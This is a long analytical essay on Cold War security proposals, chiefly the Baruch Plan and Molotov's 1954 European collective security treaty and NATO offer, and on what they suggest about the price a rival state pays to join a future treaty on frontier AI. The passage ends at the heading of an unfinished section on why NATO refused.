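# AI treaties that a major rival could join: what Cold War security proposals show about the price of accession

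## What it means for a treaty to be open to a rival

In an international treaty on artificial intelligence, states would agree in writing to limit how they build or use AI systems. The most far-reaching proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and depend above all on the United States and China, which regard each other as rivals. Governments faced a comparable problem after 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed plans to control atomic energy, reduce armies and keep the peace in Europe and Asia. Several of these plans were open to the other side, which rejected them.

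A treaty can be open to every state and still impose duties that a particular government cannot accept without abandoning something it regards as vital. The price of accession is whatever a state must stop claiming, holding or doing to become a party. This price can be trivial for Sweden and ruinous for a great power under the same treaty.

### How a state joins a treaty

Most of the legal vocabulary comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The convention does not apply to earlier treaties, but it largely codified rules that states already accepted as customary law, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Its terms therefore fit the proposals of the 1940s and 1950s well enough.

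Signing a treaty is usually a preliminary step. When a treaty is subject to ratification, a signatory consents to its obligations only by ratifying it. Until then, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not become a party. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to seek approval at home and a legislature the chance to refuse it.

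Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but the acceding state joins a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed. It can join only if the treaty provides for accession or if the negotiating states (or, later, all the parties) agree to admit it. More important for a rival, it must take the text as it stands. Unlike a government that took part in the drafting, it had no chance to remove terms it could not accept. It can seek amendments only after joining, and under the convention's default rules an amendment does not bind a party that declines it. Many Cold War offers were drafts for negotiation, which the rival would have signed and ratified rather than acceded to. But a rival faces much the same difficulty whenever the drafter treats the main terms as settled.

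A reservation is a statement by which a state joins a treaty but excludes or changes the effect of a provision for itself. A state can often use one to avoid a minor clause it finds unacceptable, but drafters may prohibit reservations. Even where they have not, the United Nations convention rules out any reservation that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. For example, a state could hardly join a ban on a weapon while reserving the right to keep it. A reservation also releases the other parties from the same provision in their dealings with the reserving state. If a small group of states has negotiated a treaty that makes sense only if each of them applies all of it, every party must accept the reservation. Security treaties between rivals are often of this kind.

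Drafters who want a rival to join can also include a without-prejudice clause, under which joining neither strengthens nor weakens any party's position on a disputed matter. Because the clause is part of the treaty and protects every party, the rival does not have to ask for special treatment.

A treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force. Drafters commonly make this depend on a fixed number of states consenting; if the text is silent, all the negotiating states must consent. Drafters can also require the consent of particular states. Requiring the rival's consent reassures governments that fear being bound when the rival is not, because nobody has any obligations until the rival joins. It also lets the rival block the treaty for everybody by doing nothing. Without this requirement, the treaty can take effect among the other parties, but it creates no obligations for a state that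 has not consented to them.

### Collective security, collective defence and arms control

The Cold War proposals mix three kinds of arrangement, sometimes within a single draft, and the price of joining differs between them.

In a system of collective security, all members, including rivals, promise to act together against any member that attacks another. The historian Roland Stromberg, in *Collective Security*, dates the idea to 1914 and traces it through the Covenant of the League of Nations and the Charter of the United Nations. He notes that people later stretched the term to cover narrower arrangements for joint defence, such as the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). NATO is more precisely a collective defence alliance, whose members promise to defend one another against states outside it. A rival can join a collective security system without changing the system's purpose, but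 an alliance loses its reason for existing if the rival it was formed against joins, as the Soviet Union offered to do with NATO in 1954.

In *Diplomacy*, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, explains why allies might hesitate to exchange an alliance for collective security. He writes that an alliance creates a more predictable and precise obligation than a fresh analysis of national interest would, while collective security leaves members to interpret each crisis when it comes. In his view, collective security adds to security only if the nations that matter hold nearly identical views. American Foreign Relations' *Collective Security* makes the objection more sharply: a workable system needs harmony among most of the powers, but powers in such harmony hardly need the system. The same essay connects collective security with a firm defence of existing borders. A state that disputes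 one of those borders would therefore come close to conceding the dispute by joining.

Arms control starts from the opposite assumption, that the parties may well fight. *No Losers*, by the arms-control scholar George Perkovich, quotes a definition of it as all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that aim to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. The parties limit what they hold or do, but they don't promise to defend one another. They usually need some form of verification, a way to check that the others are keeping their obligations. A treaty that capped the computing power used to train AI systems would resemble arms control much more than collective security, even though most of the technology is civilian.

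### Core strategic claims

A core strategic claim is a position that a state treats as vital to its security or standing. The definition is based on the state's behavior because no neutral list of vital interests exists. Governments have reasons to exaggerate what they cannot give up, and they sometimes change their minds. Still, the claims that have hindered treaties fall into four broad kinds.

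Some disputes between rivals concern territory and status: where a border runs, which government represents a country, or whether a territory is a state at all. According to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties, governments disagreed during the Cold War over whether East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam counted as states. Opening a treaty to "all states" therefore raised the question of whether these three could join, which had nothing to do with the treaty's subject. A Western government that welcomed East Germany as a party risked appearing to recognise it.

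Other conditions concern alliances. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men for the Chinese, Soviet and American armed forces and 650,000 each for the French and British, almost the same figures that Western governments had proposed in 1952. But it would agree only if states closed their military bases on foreign territory. In *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960), the political scientist Joseph Nogee read this condition as a demand to dissolve NATO and SEATO, its counterpart in Southeast Asia.

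Weapons and capabilities, including a technological lead, form another group. In 1948 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called on the major powers to cut their troops by one third. The Soviet army was much larger, so an equal percentage cut would have made Western inferiority in manpower permanent, while the United States relied on its atomic weapons to make up the difference.

Finally, states claim a right to secrecy or control at home, meaning they can keep foreigners away from their factories, laboratories and records. The Soviet Union objected for years to international controls over its production of atomic energy, because they would have covered a potentially major industry. Nogee lists the infringement of national sovereignty among the main reasons post-war hopes for disarmament failed.

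One clause can involve several of these claims at once. For example, inspection of an atomic plant exposes a state's secrets and limits what the plant can make. A government that objects may stress whichever complaint sounds better in public.

### Four questions about any offer

Opening a treaty to "all states" can lead to disputes about which entities are states. To avoid them, Cold War drafters often used the Vienna formula, which admits members of the United Nations or its specialised agencies, parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice and, in some treaties, any other state that the General Assembly invites. Politics still decided who could join under this formula. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) records the difficulty over entities that otherwise appeared to be states but could join neither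 the United Nations nor the Court's Statute because a permanent member of the Security Council opposed them.

The negotiators of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty named the British, Soviet and American governments as joint depositaries, the keepers of the treaty's papers, so that a government could lodge its consent in a capital that recognised it. The United Nations handbook describes joint depositaries as a Cold War method for seeking universal participation where negotiators could not acknowledge certain governments. Status still matters where the UN Secretary-General is the depositary. He follows a 1971 General Assembly resolution that recognised Beijing's representatives as the only legitimate ones for China, and does not accept treaty instruments from Taiwan.

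Joining a treaty can require a rival to give up more than the operative clauses state, because membership may imply other concessions, such as recognition of a border or of another party. It also matters how deep the treaty is, or how far it makes its parties behave differently from how they would without it. Drafters can nearly always make a treaty easier to join by demanding less, but this can make it shallower. Political scientists have since modelled this trade-off formally.

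Whether a rival can accept a concession may depend on whether it must act before or after the others. A concession that looks fair over ten years may be intolerable in the first. Timing was the central issue in the manpower talks of 1957. On 30 April the Soviet Union accepted the American figure of 2.5 million men for a first stage, but demanded prior agreement on a second stage of 1.5 million. According to Nogee, the United States needed at least two million men to staff its bases around the world. Accepting the second figure would have meant bringing many of them home, so the Soviet plan in effect postponed the break-up of the Western alliances. The American counter-proposal that summer also began at 2.5 million, but made further cuts depend on progress in political disputes. Both sides could accept the first stage, but they could not agree on what it would commit them to.

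The right to vote on disputes is little reassurance to a rival that expects to lose every vote. In the Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, the United States insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union was well known to oppose any change to the veto. The make-up of negotiating bodies was also disputed. In 1957 the General Assembly enlarged the UN Disarmament Commission from twelve members, ten of them tied to the United States by military treaties, to twenty-five, sixteen of them American allies. The Soviet Union boycotted the enlarged commission. By 1959 the powers had settled on a new committee with five states from each bloc.

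### Offers made to be refused

The government drafting a treaty may not want its rival to join. Disarmament was popular with publics everywhere, so a government could hope to gain from proposing it whether or not the proposal succeeded. Nogee argued that every plan from either side combined features with wide popular appeal with at least one feature, which he called the "joker", that the other side could not possibly accept. The joker forced the rival to reject the plan, and the proposing government could then accuse the rival of opposing disarmament altogether.

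Nogee thought the tactic explained why the two sides kept appearing to draw closer without ever reaching agreement, since a negotiator could safely drop one joker when another was ready. The 1956 dispute over manpower limits shows how hard this was to judge from outside. The Soviet Union had come to favour the 1 to 1.5 million that the West had once suggested, but the United States categorically rejected that figure and proposed 2.5 million instead. Harold Stassen, the American delegate, replied that the Soviet side had taken up the old numbers while refusing the conditions that had come with them. That may have been a fair answer, but a government that had never expected its figures to be accepted would have said the same.

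A state can aim a treaty offer mainly at its rival's allies. If they find it attractive and the rival refuses, the rival and its allies end up arguing with each other, and the state that made the offer gains even without a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues more generally that states often use arms-control negotiations to advance competitive agendas in the name of peace, and warns against treating the mere existence of talks as a sign of cooperation.

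This makes refusals hard to interpret. If the Soviet Union rejected a plan, the terms may have been too demanding, or the United States may have set them to ensure rejection. An unacceptable clause is weak evidence of bad faith, because a government may sincerely refuse to disarm without inspection even when it knows that the other side will never admit inspectors. Nogee conceded that some jokers may have been bargaining points, and others left over from unresolved disputes within a bureaucracy. He also found the pattern clearer in Soviet proposals than in Western ones, but he was writing in 1960 and relied largely on published records. Historians still have few Soviet documents, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes, so Soviet motives remain harder to establish.

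A refusal is more informative about the rival's limits. A joker, a clause meant to make the other side refuse, works only if the drafter has correctly identified something that side will not surrender, so even a cynical offer can help identify a core strategic claim. The refusal does not show whether the rival would have accepted the same plan without that clause. The best evidence on that question comes from cases in which one side actually dropped its objection or its condition.

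In the talks on a nuclear test ban, for example, the Soviet Union reversed its earlier policy on 14 June 1957 and agreed to international supervision of a ban, with control posts on its own territory. The United States accepted in principle, then added the condition that both sides also stop producing fissile material for weapons, under controls that the Soviet Union was known to oppose. Nogee counted this condition as the American joker. The United States formally dropped it early in 1959, when negotiators were already meeting in Geneva. At the start of 1960 they were arguing over the details of the control system.

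## 1946 to 1948: the Baruch Plan and the Soviet counter-proposal

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June it proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country, and promised to dispose of its bombs once the controls worked. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. Neither government joined the other's scheme, though each could have done so.

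Both proposals went to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states that the General Assembly had created in January. Its terms of reference came from a bargain at a foreign ministers' conference in Moscow the month before. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, the United States wanted the commission to proceed by separate stages, each building confidence for the next. The Soviet Union agreed mainly because the Western governments accepted a close link between the commission and the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The two governments spent much of the next three years arguing about stages and the veto.

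### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The American plan began as the work of technical advisers. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to study what controls the United States would need. The committee turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power authority. The board's best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The State Department released their report in March.

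Most of the steps that lead to atomic power also lead to a bomb, so a country with a lawful atomic industry would be well on the way to a weapon. The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could make this safe. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium and other raw material for atomic fuel and run every dangerous plant itself. Nations could keep their own power stations, fuelled with "denatured" material that was supposedly useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that denaturing is not technically possible, although experts believed at the time that it was.

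The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The consultants estimated that a government that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a significant threat. They expected the other members to go to war with conventional weapons before then, but prescribed no penalties. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security. A history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory also stresses that the report relied on openness and on cooperation between the two powers.

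Acheson's committee insisted on setting out stages, which the consultants had not wanted to do. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, argued that the United States had sent its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies, so a transfer in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan, but gave way because they expected somebody else to write the passage if they refused. In their new section, they assured American readers that all the operating plants would be in the United States during the transition, so the country would have the advantage if the system broke down. Acheson added in his covering letter that the United States would not have to stop making bombs until some stage after the authority opened.

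### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch had already promised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would not disclose anything without safeguards or sign anything without the consent of Congress. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and he changed it in two main ways.

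Baruch narrowed what the authority would own. It would own or manage only activities potentially dangerous to world security, and license or inspect the rest. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as leaving mining and refining to private industry.

Baruch's other change was to add penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. They would apply to states that made or possessed a bomb, seized one of the authority's plants or obstructed its work. Baruch thought the warning time might be as short as three months, too little for a debate in the Council. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable, but Truman approved it. It reversed the American position in the 1945 negotiations on the United Nations Charter, when the United States had strongly supported the veto so that the Council could not send American forces into action without Washington's consent.

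Zaidi and Dafoe count a survey of Soviet raw materials, to come before any American concession, among the plan's most one-sided features. But Baruch did not invent it. Wu shows that the consultants had already made such a survey the necessary first step in their original draft, before Acheson's committee insisted that they add a section on stages. The consultants regarded the survey as an operational requirement, since an authority could not control ore it had not found.

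Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with two draft resolutions. The first proposed a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, under which states would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass domestic laws to punish violators. The second would set up committees to study the exchange of scientific information and ways to ensure compliance. Gromyko's proposals left the veto in place. Nogee later judged that they were not a plan at all, because they stated principles and left the form of control deliberately vague.

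### Who gives up what first

Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits at the start while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up so little in the early stages that it could abandon the process and lose almost nothing.

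The later stages offered Moscow little more certainty. Baruch said that the United States would yield control of its plants "to the extent required by each stage", but neither his speech nor the American memoranda that followed set a date for disposing of the bombs. When Soviet delegates asked for one, the majority on the commission replied that disposal would come once the safeguards in operation gave everyone security. The majority also wanted the commission to decide when each stage was complete. Because the United States could usually count on most of the votes there, Moscow had reason to think that Washington would decide when it had to meet its own obligation.

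Gromyko's sequence had the same defect in reverse. The United States would have lost its bombs within three months, and Soviet representatives acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on controls. If that agreement never came, the Soviet Union would still have had its larger army and an atomic programme that no foreigner had inspected. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. In October Baruch asked publicly why America alone should disarm as a gesture of goodwill.

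The two sides could not agree on what disarming meant. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring states to destroy finished and unfinished weapons. The American representative answered that the real danger was the nuclear fuel, which would remain after the weapons were dismantled. The Soviet representative would not discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons, and the delegates did not agree on how to define "destruction".

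An earlier American plan, which Byrnes took to Moscow in December 1945, also had stages but allowed work on one to begin before the previous one was complete. Overlapping stages might have shortened the period in which one side was exposed, but they would not have removed it, because one side would still have had to disclose or dismantle something first.

### The price for each side

The Baruch Plan would formally have imposed the same duties on every country, but the United States and the Soviet Union started from such different positions that joining would have required unequal concessions from them.

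| Claim | Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan | United States under the Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Its bomb programme, before it had produced a bomb | Its monopoly and its bombs, at a stage still to be fixed |
| Secrecy | The location of its ores and plants, and its control over foreigners' movements | Basic scientific information early, practical knowledge later, and access for inspectors |
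| Veto | The power to block punishment of itself or an ally | The same power, in a Council where it had more friends |
| Industry | National ownership of atomic fuel and dangerous plants it hoped to build | National ownership of fuel and of large plants already running |

Giving up secrecy may have been the hardest of these concessions for Moscow. The commission's first report called for inspectors to have access to every member's territory, unhindered by national or local authorities. The commission tried to soften this in its second report with 21 detailed proposals, some of which required warrants or special consent for searches. But the report still provided for ground and aerial surveys, and for searches for hidden plants. An inspector who found a Soviet plant would also have shown American bombers where it was. Moscow had reason to fear this, since several American generals at the time,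 including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to prevent a Soviet bomb.

Soviet officials also did not expect the authority to be neutral. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, predicted in 1946 that any such organisation would in reality probably be American. If he was right, ownership by the authority would have let a body under American influence decide where the Soviet Union could build an atomic industry.

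The United States would have given up less at first, but the loss would still have been real. Washington relied on the bomb to counter the Soviet army in Europe, even though the stockpile was tiny (13 bombs at the end of 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe). Many officials also believed the monopoly gave them leverage in other disputes. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have lost both advantages at once, while the Soviet Union would have given up only a weapon it did not yet have.

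### The vote and the end of the talks

At the end of December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority could not bind the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most. Baruch and his staff then resigned, and the report went to the Security Council, which sent the question back to the commission in March 1947.

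The Soviet position moved a little. Moscow proposed twelve amendments to the report and accepted inspection of declared plants at set intervals, though it still opposed inspectors living permanently in the country. American officials dismissed this as mostly bookkeeping, and the majority complained that it virtually ignored hidden plants. Another amendment would have let the control body make decisions "in appropriate cases" by majority vote. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu follows, thought that delegates should have explored the phrase because it shifted the argument from the Security Council's veto to the powers of the control body, a far less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch's rigidity for the missed opportunity, but by her own account he had resigned before the Soviet Union made the offer, so he was not the only one being rigid.

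The commission's second report, in September 1947, added detail but did not narrow the differences. In its third, on 17 May 1948, the commission admitted deadlock and repeated word for word the first report's passage on stages. The General Assembly pressed the powers to continue, and they suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Was the offer sincere, and could another text have worked?

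Whether the proposal was sincere depends on whose intentions are at issue. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed in their plan, but they are much less sure of Baruch. They report the historian Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed his version as an obvious propaganda ploy. They also suggest more ordinary motives, namely that he wanted a plan of his own, to limit the risk to the United States from Soviet cheating, and to protect private industry. Wu adds that Baruch had hoped to negotiate general disarmament. When Byrnes refused, Baruch may have tried to make the atomic agreement as tight as possible instead.

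The ban on the veto looks much like one of Nogee's jokers, clauses meant to make the other side refuse. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it strategically useless, because the other members could act against a serious violator, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Yet Baruch defended the clause so insistently in public that he left himself little room to drop it, which suggests conviction or vanity at least as much as calculation. The administration's attitude is clearer. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 it had lost whatever hope it had and continued the talks for propaganda.

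Wu wrote in 1972 that outsiders still did not know for certain the reasoning behind Soviet policy. Later historians had more evidence from the Soviet side. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on several of them, including David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, to conclude that Stalin fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. In this account, Gromyko's proposal was propaganda and perhaps a way to learn more about the American programme. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The remark is a late recollection, but it suggests that each leader refused partly because of what he expected the other to do.

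Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes might have been enough. They argue that monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. Both governments also thought they could manage without a treaty. American officials believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and that their monopoly would last for years, while Stalin thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. Most of the changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have produced agreement are to the circumstances rather than the treaty's terms. They include Stalin dying in 1945, rough equality in both atomic and conventional forces, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, and leaders far more afraid of an arms race.

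This argument is persuasive, but the drafting still mattered. Washington could have dropped the ban on the veto without giving up much, and a firm date for ending bomb production would have addressed one of Moscow's most specific complaints. Neither change would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors. The United States never offered Stalin a fairer text, though if the historians are right about him, he would probably have refused that too.

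### What writers on AI take from the case

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their study to find lessons for powerful new technologies, including AI. Encouragingly, they found that a sudden and frightening technology can make radical proposals respectable, and that even hard-headed officials may support them for a time. But that support can be shallow or cynical, secrecy damages trust and the quality of decisions, and a government that offers cooperation takes real strategic risks. They doubt that better policymaking alone would have made international control succeed in 1946.

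Zaidi and Dafoe also describe how AI differs from atomic energy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled atomic energy in its early decades. AI already has wide commercial uses, its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and verification looks more difficult. On the other hand, they judged in 2021 that relations between the great powers were less zero-sum than in the 1940s. Another difference affects the order of steps. The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, so a state that is behind can eventually have enough. They saw no such plateau for AI. If they are right, a government asked to pause while its rival keeps a lead could not assume that the gap would stop mattering.

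*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that software is hard to detect, that companies do much of the research, and that governments disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without supplying a model to copy, because it can give analysts concepts, show them what is likely to fail, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. In 2024, for example, Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control while acknowledging that it would require states to give up sovereignty.

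Hatz's defence works best for warnings, but a warning depends on identifying the cause of the failure correctly. She reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI treaty as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers concluded when each was vulnerable to the other. The inference is sensible, but if Stalin would have refused an equal bargain too, fairness is necessary for agreement but may be far from sufficient.

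Other sources draw lessons about institutions from the plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would serve humanity, and that AI agreements should make this politically easier. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology, though Galilei is unsure which lessons matter most. The two suggestions can conflict, since narrower controls require countries to give up less sovereignty but leave a rival more room to advance outside them.

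*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. This would make a treaty in stages harder to carry out, because each side has to judge whether the other's concession matches its own. The negotiators of 1946 faced a milder form of this problem. The paper also argues that an AI race, unlike earlier arms races, carries the risk that humans lose control of the technology altogether. A leading state that believed this would have a reason to slow down even while ahead, which few American officials felt they had in 1946.

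Some researchers therefore want to control the advanced chips used to train AI systems, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed to control uranium. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that a trained model can spread in a way that has no direct nuclear equivalent. The 1947 dispute over "destruction" would probably recur and be harder to resolve. Inspectors could have weighed the fuel from a dismantled bomb, but a government that deleted a model would have to convince its rival that no copy remained.

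## 1954 to 1955: the Soviet treaty on European collective security and the offer to join NATO

On 10 February 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed a treaty under which all the states of Europe would defend one another against attack. He made the proposal in Berlin, at a conference with the American, British and French foreign ministers, who had come mainly to discuss Germany. Seven weeks later Moscow offered to admit the United States to the treaty and said it was ready to discuss joining NATO. The Western governments turned down both ideas. In the autumn of 1955 they offered a European security treaty of their own, which the Soviet leadership refused.

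By then both sides accepted, at least in public, that one treaty could cover both Eastern and Western Europe. They still disagreed about Germany, and each side's offer required the other to make concessions on it.

### The army Molotov wanted to stop

In October 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, had proposed a European army under a European defence ministry. The proposal became the European Defence Community (EDC), which would have placed West German soldiers under supranational bodies with a joint budget. By early 1954 France had still not ratified the EDC agreements, and many French people feared German rearmament in any form.

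Geoffrey Roberts's *A Chance for Peace?* (2008), based on Soviet foreign ministry files, describes the different lessons the two sides drew from the 1930s. Western officials thought that punishing Germany had encouraged German nationalism and that a disarmed, neutral Germany would not stay that way for long, so they preferred to tie it to an alliance. Molotov pointed out that Hitler had come to power through elections and then started a war, which had cost the Soviet Union some 25 million lives.

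Moscow had already tried to keep West Germany out of the Western camp. In March 1952, under Stalin, it proposed a united Germany that could have its own armed forces but could not join an alliance against its former enemies, which would have ruled out both NATO and the EDC. The Western governments replied that Germans should first freely elect a government, which could then join any defensive association it chose. The exchange of notes ended within the year without agreement.

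After Stalin's death in March 1953, the Soviet foreign ministry took up the problem again, and by the end of the year it had changed the order of the steps. Europe would first set up a security system, within which a German settlement would be easier to reach. The Western governments wanted to settle the German question first. As in the atomic talks of 1946, each side wanted the other to make the riskier concession early.

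### Molotov's draft, article by article

CVCE's *Draft general European Treaty on collective security in Europe* (2013), from a Luxembourg archive on European integration, reproduces all eleven articles of the Soviet draft. Under Article 1, any European state could join, whatever its social system. East and West Germany would be parties with equal rights until they united, after which the single German state could join on the general terms. The Western powers did not recognise East Germany, and the Bonn government claimed to speak for all Germans, so joining would have meant accepting East Germany as a state without the treaty saying so. The article protected the rights of the four occupying powers over the German question but offered no similar protection to a government that wanted to join without accepting that there were two German states.

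Under Articles 2 and 3, the parties would renounce force against one another, settle disputes peacefully, and consult whenever any of them saw a danger of attack in Europe. The main promise, in Article 4, was that an armed attack in Europe on any party would count as an attack on all, and each of the others would have to help the victim "by all the means at its disposal", including armed force. NATO's treaty is looser because it requires each ally to take only such action as it "deems necessary".

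The attacker could be any state or group of states, so the promise also covered an attack by one party on another, which made this collective security in the strict sense. But Article 5 left the parties to agree later on how to give military help, and the draft did not say who would decide which state was the attacker. Kissinger's objection to collective security applies here, because a small country would have had to rely on governments in opposing camps to agree on who had attacked in the middle of a war.

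The main concessions required of the West were in Articles 7 and 10. Article 7 barred the parties from entering any coalition, alliance or agreement whose purposes contradicted those of the treaty. Article 10 let their existing treaties stand if the principles and purposes of those treaties conformed to the new one. The draft did not mention NATO or the EDC, and it gave nobody the authority to judge what conformed. The Soviet government already called both organisations aggressive and regarded its own treaties with the governments of Eastern Europe as peaceful. A Western government could have argued the reverse, so the parties would probably have begun by disputing which alliances the treaty required them to give up.

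The organisation would have been weak. Article 8 provided for regular conferences, a permanent political committee that could only make recommendations, and a military consultative body whose duties the parties would define "in due course". The parties would report any action in self-defence to the Security Council (Article 6), and the treaty would last fifty years (Article 11).

Article 9 gave the United States and communist China the status of observers, in recognition of the special responsibility of the Security Council's permanent members. NATO's leading member would therefore have been only an observer in discussions of Europe's defence. The reference to permanent members was also awkward. The government on Taiwan then held China's seat, so accepting the article would have come close to treating Beijing as the rightful holder.

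Molotov attached a plan for Germany. The occupying powers would withdraw their troops within six months, except for small contingents, and could send them back if their part of Germany was threatened. The two German states would have only police units, under four-power inspection. The terms were the same for all the occupying powers, but Soviet troops could have stopped in Poland, while American troops might have had to cross the Atlantic.

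When Molotov reached the clause on observers, the Western delegates laughed. C. D. Jackson, President Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, wrote that this took the Russians completely by surprise. Roberts complains that historians often repeat this story but omit what Molotov said afterwards. On 15 February he told the ministers that they could reword or drop the clause. Two days later he said that NATO might be amended to end the two sides' disagreement about its character. He still opposed the EDC and called his treaty an alternative to it. Molotov was willing to negotiate over American exclusion within a week, but the purpose of his treaty was to prevent West German rearmament.

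### The offer of 31 March

Back in Moscow, Molotov asked his deputy Andrei Gromyko to draft a new approach. The Wilson Center's *Molotov's Proposal that the USSR Join NATO, March 1954*, introduced by Roberts, contains the memorandum that Molotov sent on 26 March to Georgy Malenkov, the prime minister, and Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader. Molotov did not usually justify a proposal to them at such length.

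Molotov reported that the draft treaty had gone down well with parts of the Western European public, especially in France, but that supporters of the EDC were accusing Moscow of wanting to push the Americans out of Europe and destroy NATO. He proposed to weaken the first charge by admitting the United States as a full party, while China would remain an observer. Gaston Palewski, a Gaullist politician, had suggested to the Soviet ambassador in Paris that Moscow admit the Americans as an occupying power in Germany, which would have made their membership temporary. Molotov advised against calling it temporary, because that would not help the campaign against the EDC.

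To answer the second argument, Moscow would raise the possibility of joining NATO. Molotov thought the Western governments would most likely refuse, which would expose them as organisers of a military bloc against other states and help the opponents of the EDC. But a refusal could also damage Soviet prestige. Gromyko had written in his first draft that the Soviet Union would join on certain conditions. Molotov replaced this with a statement that it was ready to examine the question with the other interested parties, so that nobody could say NATO had rejected a Soviet application.

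Molotov said it would be a great success if NATO accepted the Soviet offer, because Soviet membership would radically change NATO's character and, combined with the general treaty, undermine the EDC and the rearmament of West Germany. Moscow would then have to ask all the members to commit, perhaps in a joint declaration, not to interfere in other states' internal affairs. It would also have to raise the issue of American military bases in Europe and seek a reduction of armed forces.

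The note sent to the three Western governments on 31 March included none of these conditions. Molotov thought a general sentence about world peace and the security of peoples was enough for the moment. A Western government that welcomed the offer would therefore have learned the conditions only after talks had begun, and the question of bases concerned the main reason Western Europeans valued the alliance.

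As a condition of Soviet membership, Molotov wanted NATO's members to promise not to interfere in other states' affairs. He wrote that the alliance was directed against the "democratic movement" in capitalist countries, by which he meant mainly communists and their allies. The promise might also have given Moscow an answer to complaints about Eastern Europe. VoxUkraine's *MANIPULATION* (2024), a fact-check of claims about the episode, instead takes the passage on non-interference as a sign that Molotov knew his country would have to meet democratic standards it was not ready for, but that reading fits the text less well.

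Gromyko had already said in 1951 that the Soviet Union would like to join NATO if it were directed against German aggression, and in August 1952 Stalin joked to the French ambassador about joining. Roberts accepts that both men were scoring points. He thinks the note of March 1954 was also meant to score points, but that it was a serious proposal as well.

### Why NATO refused

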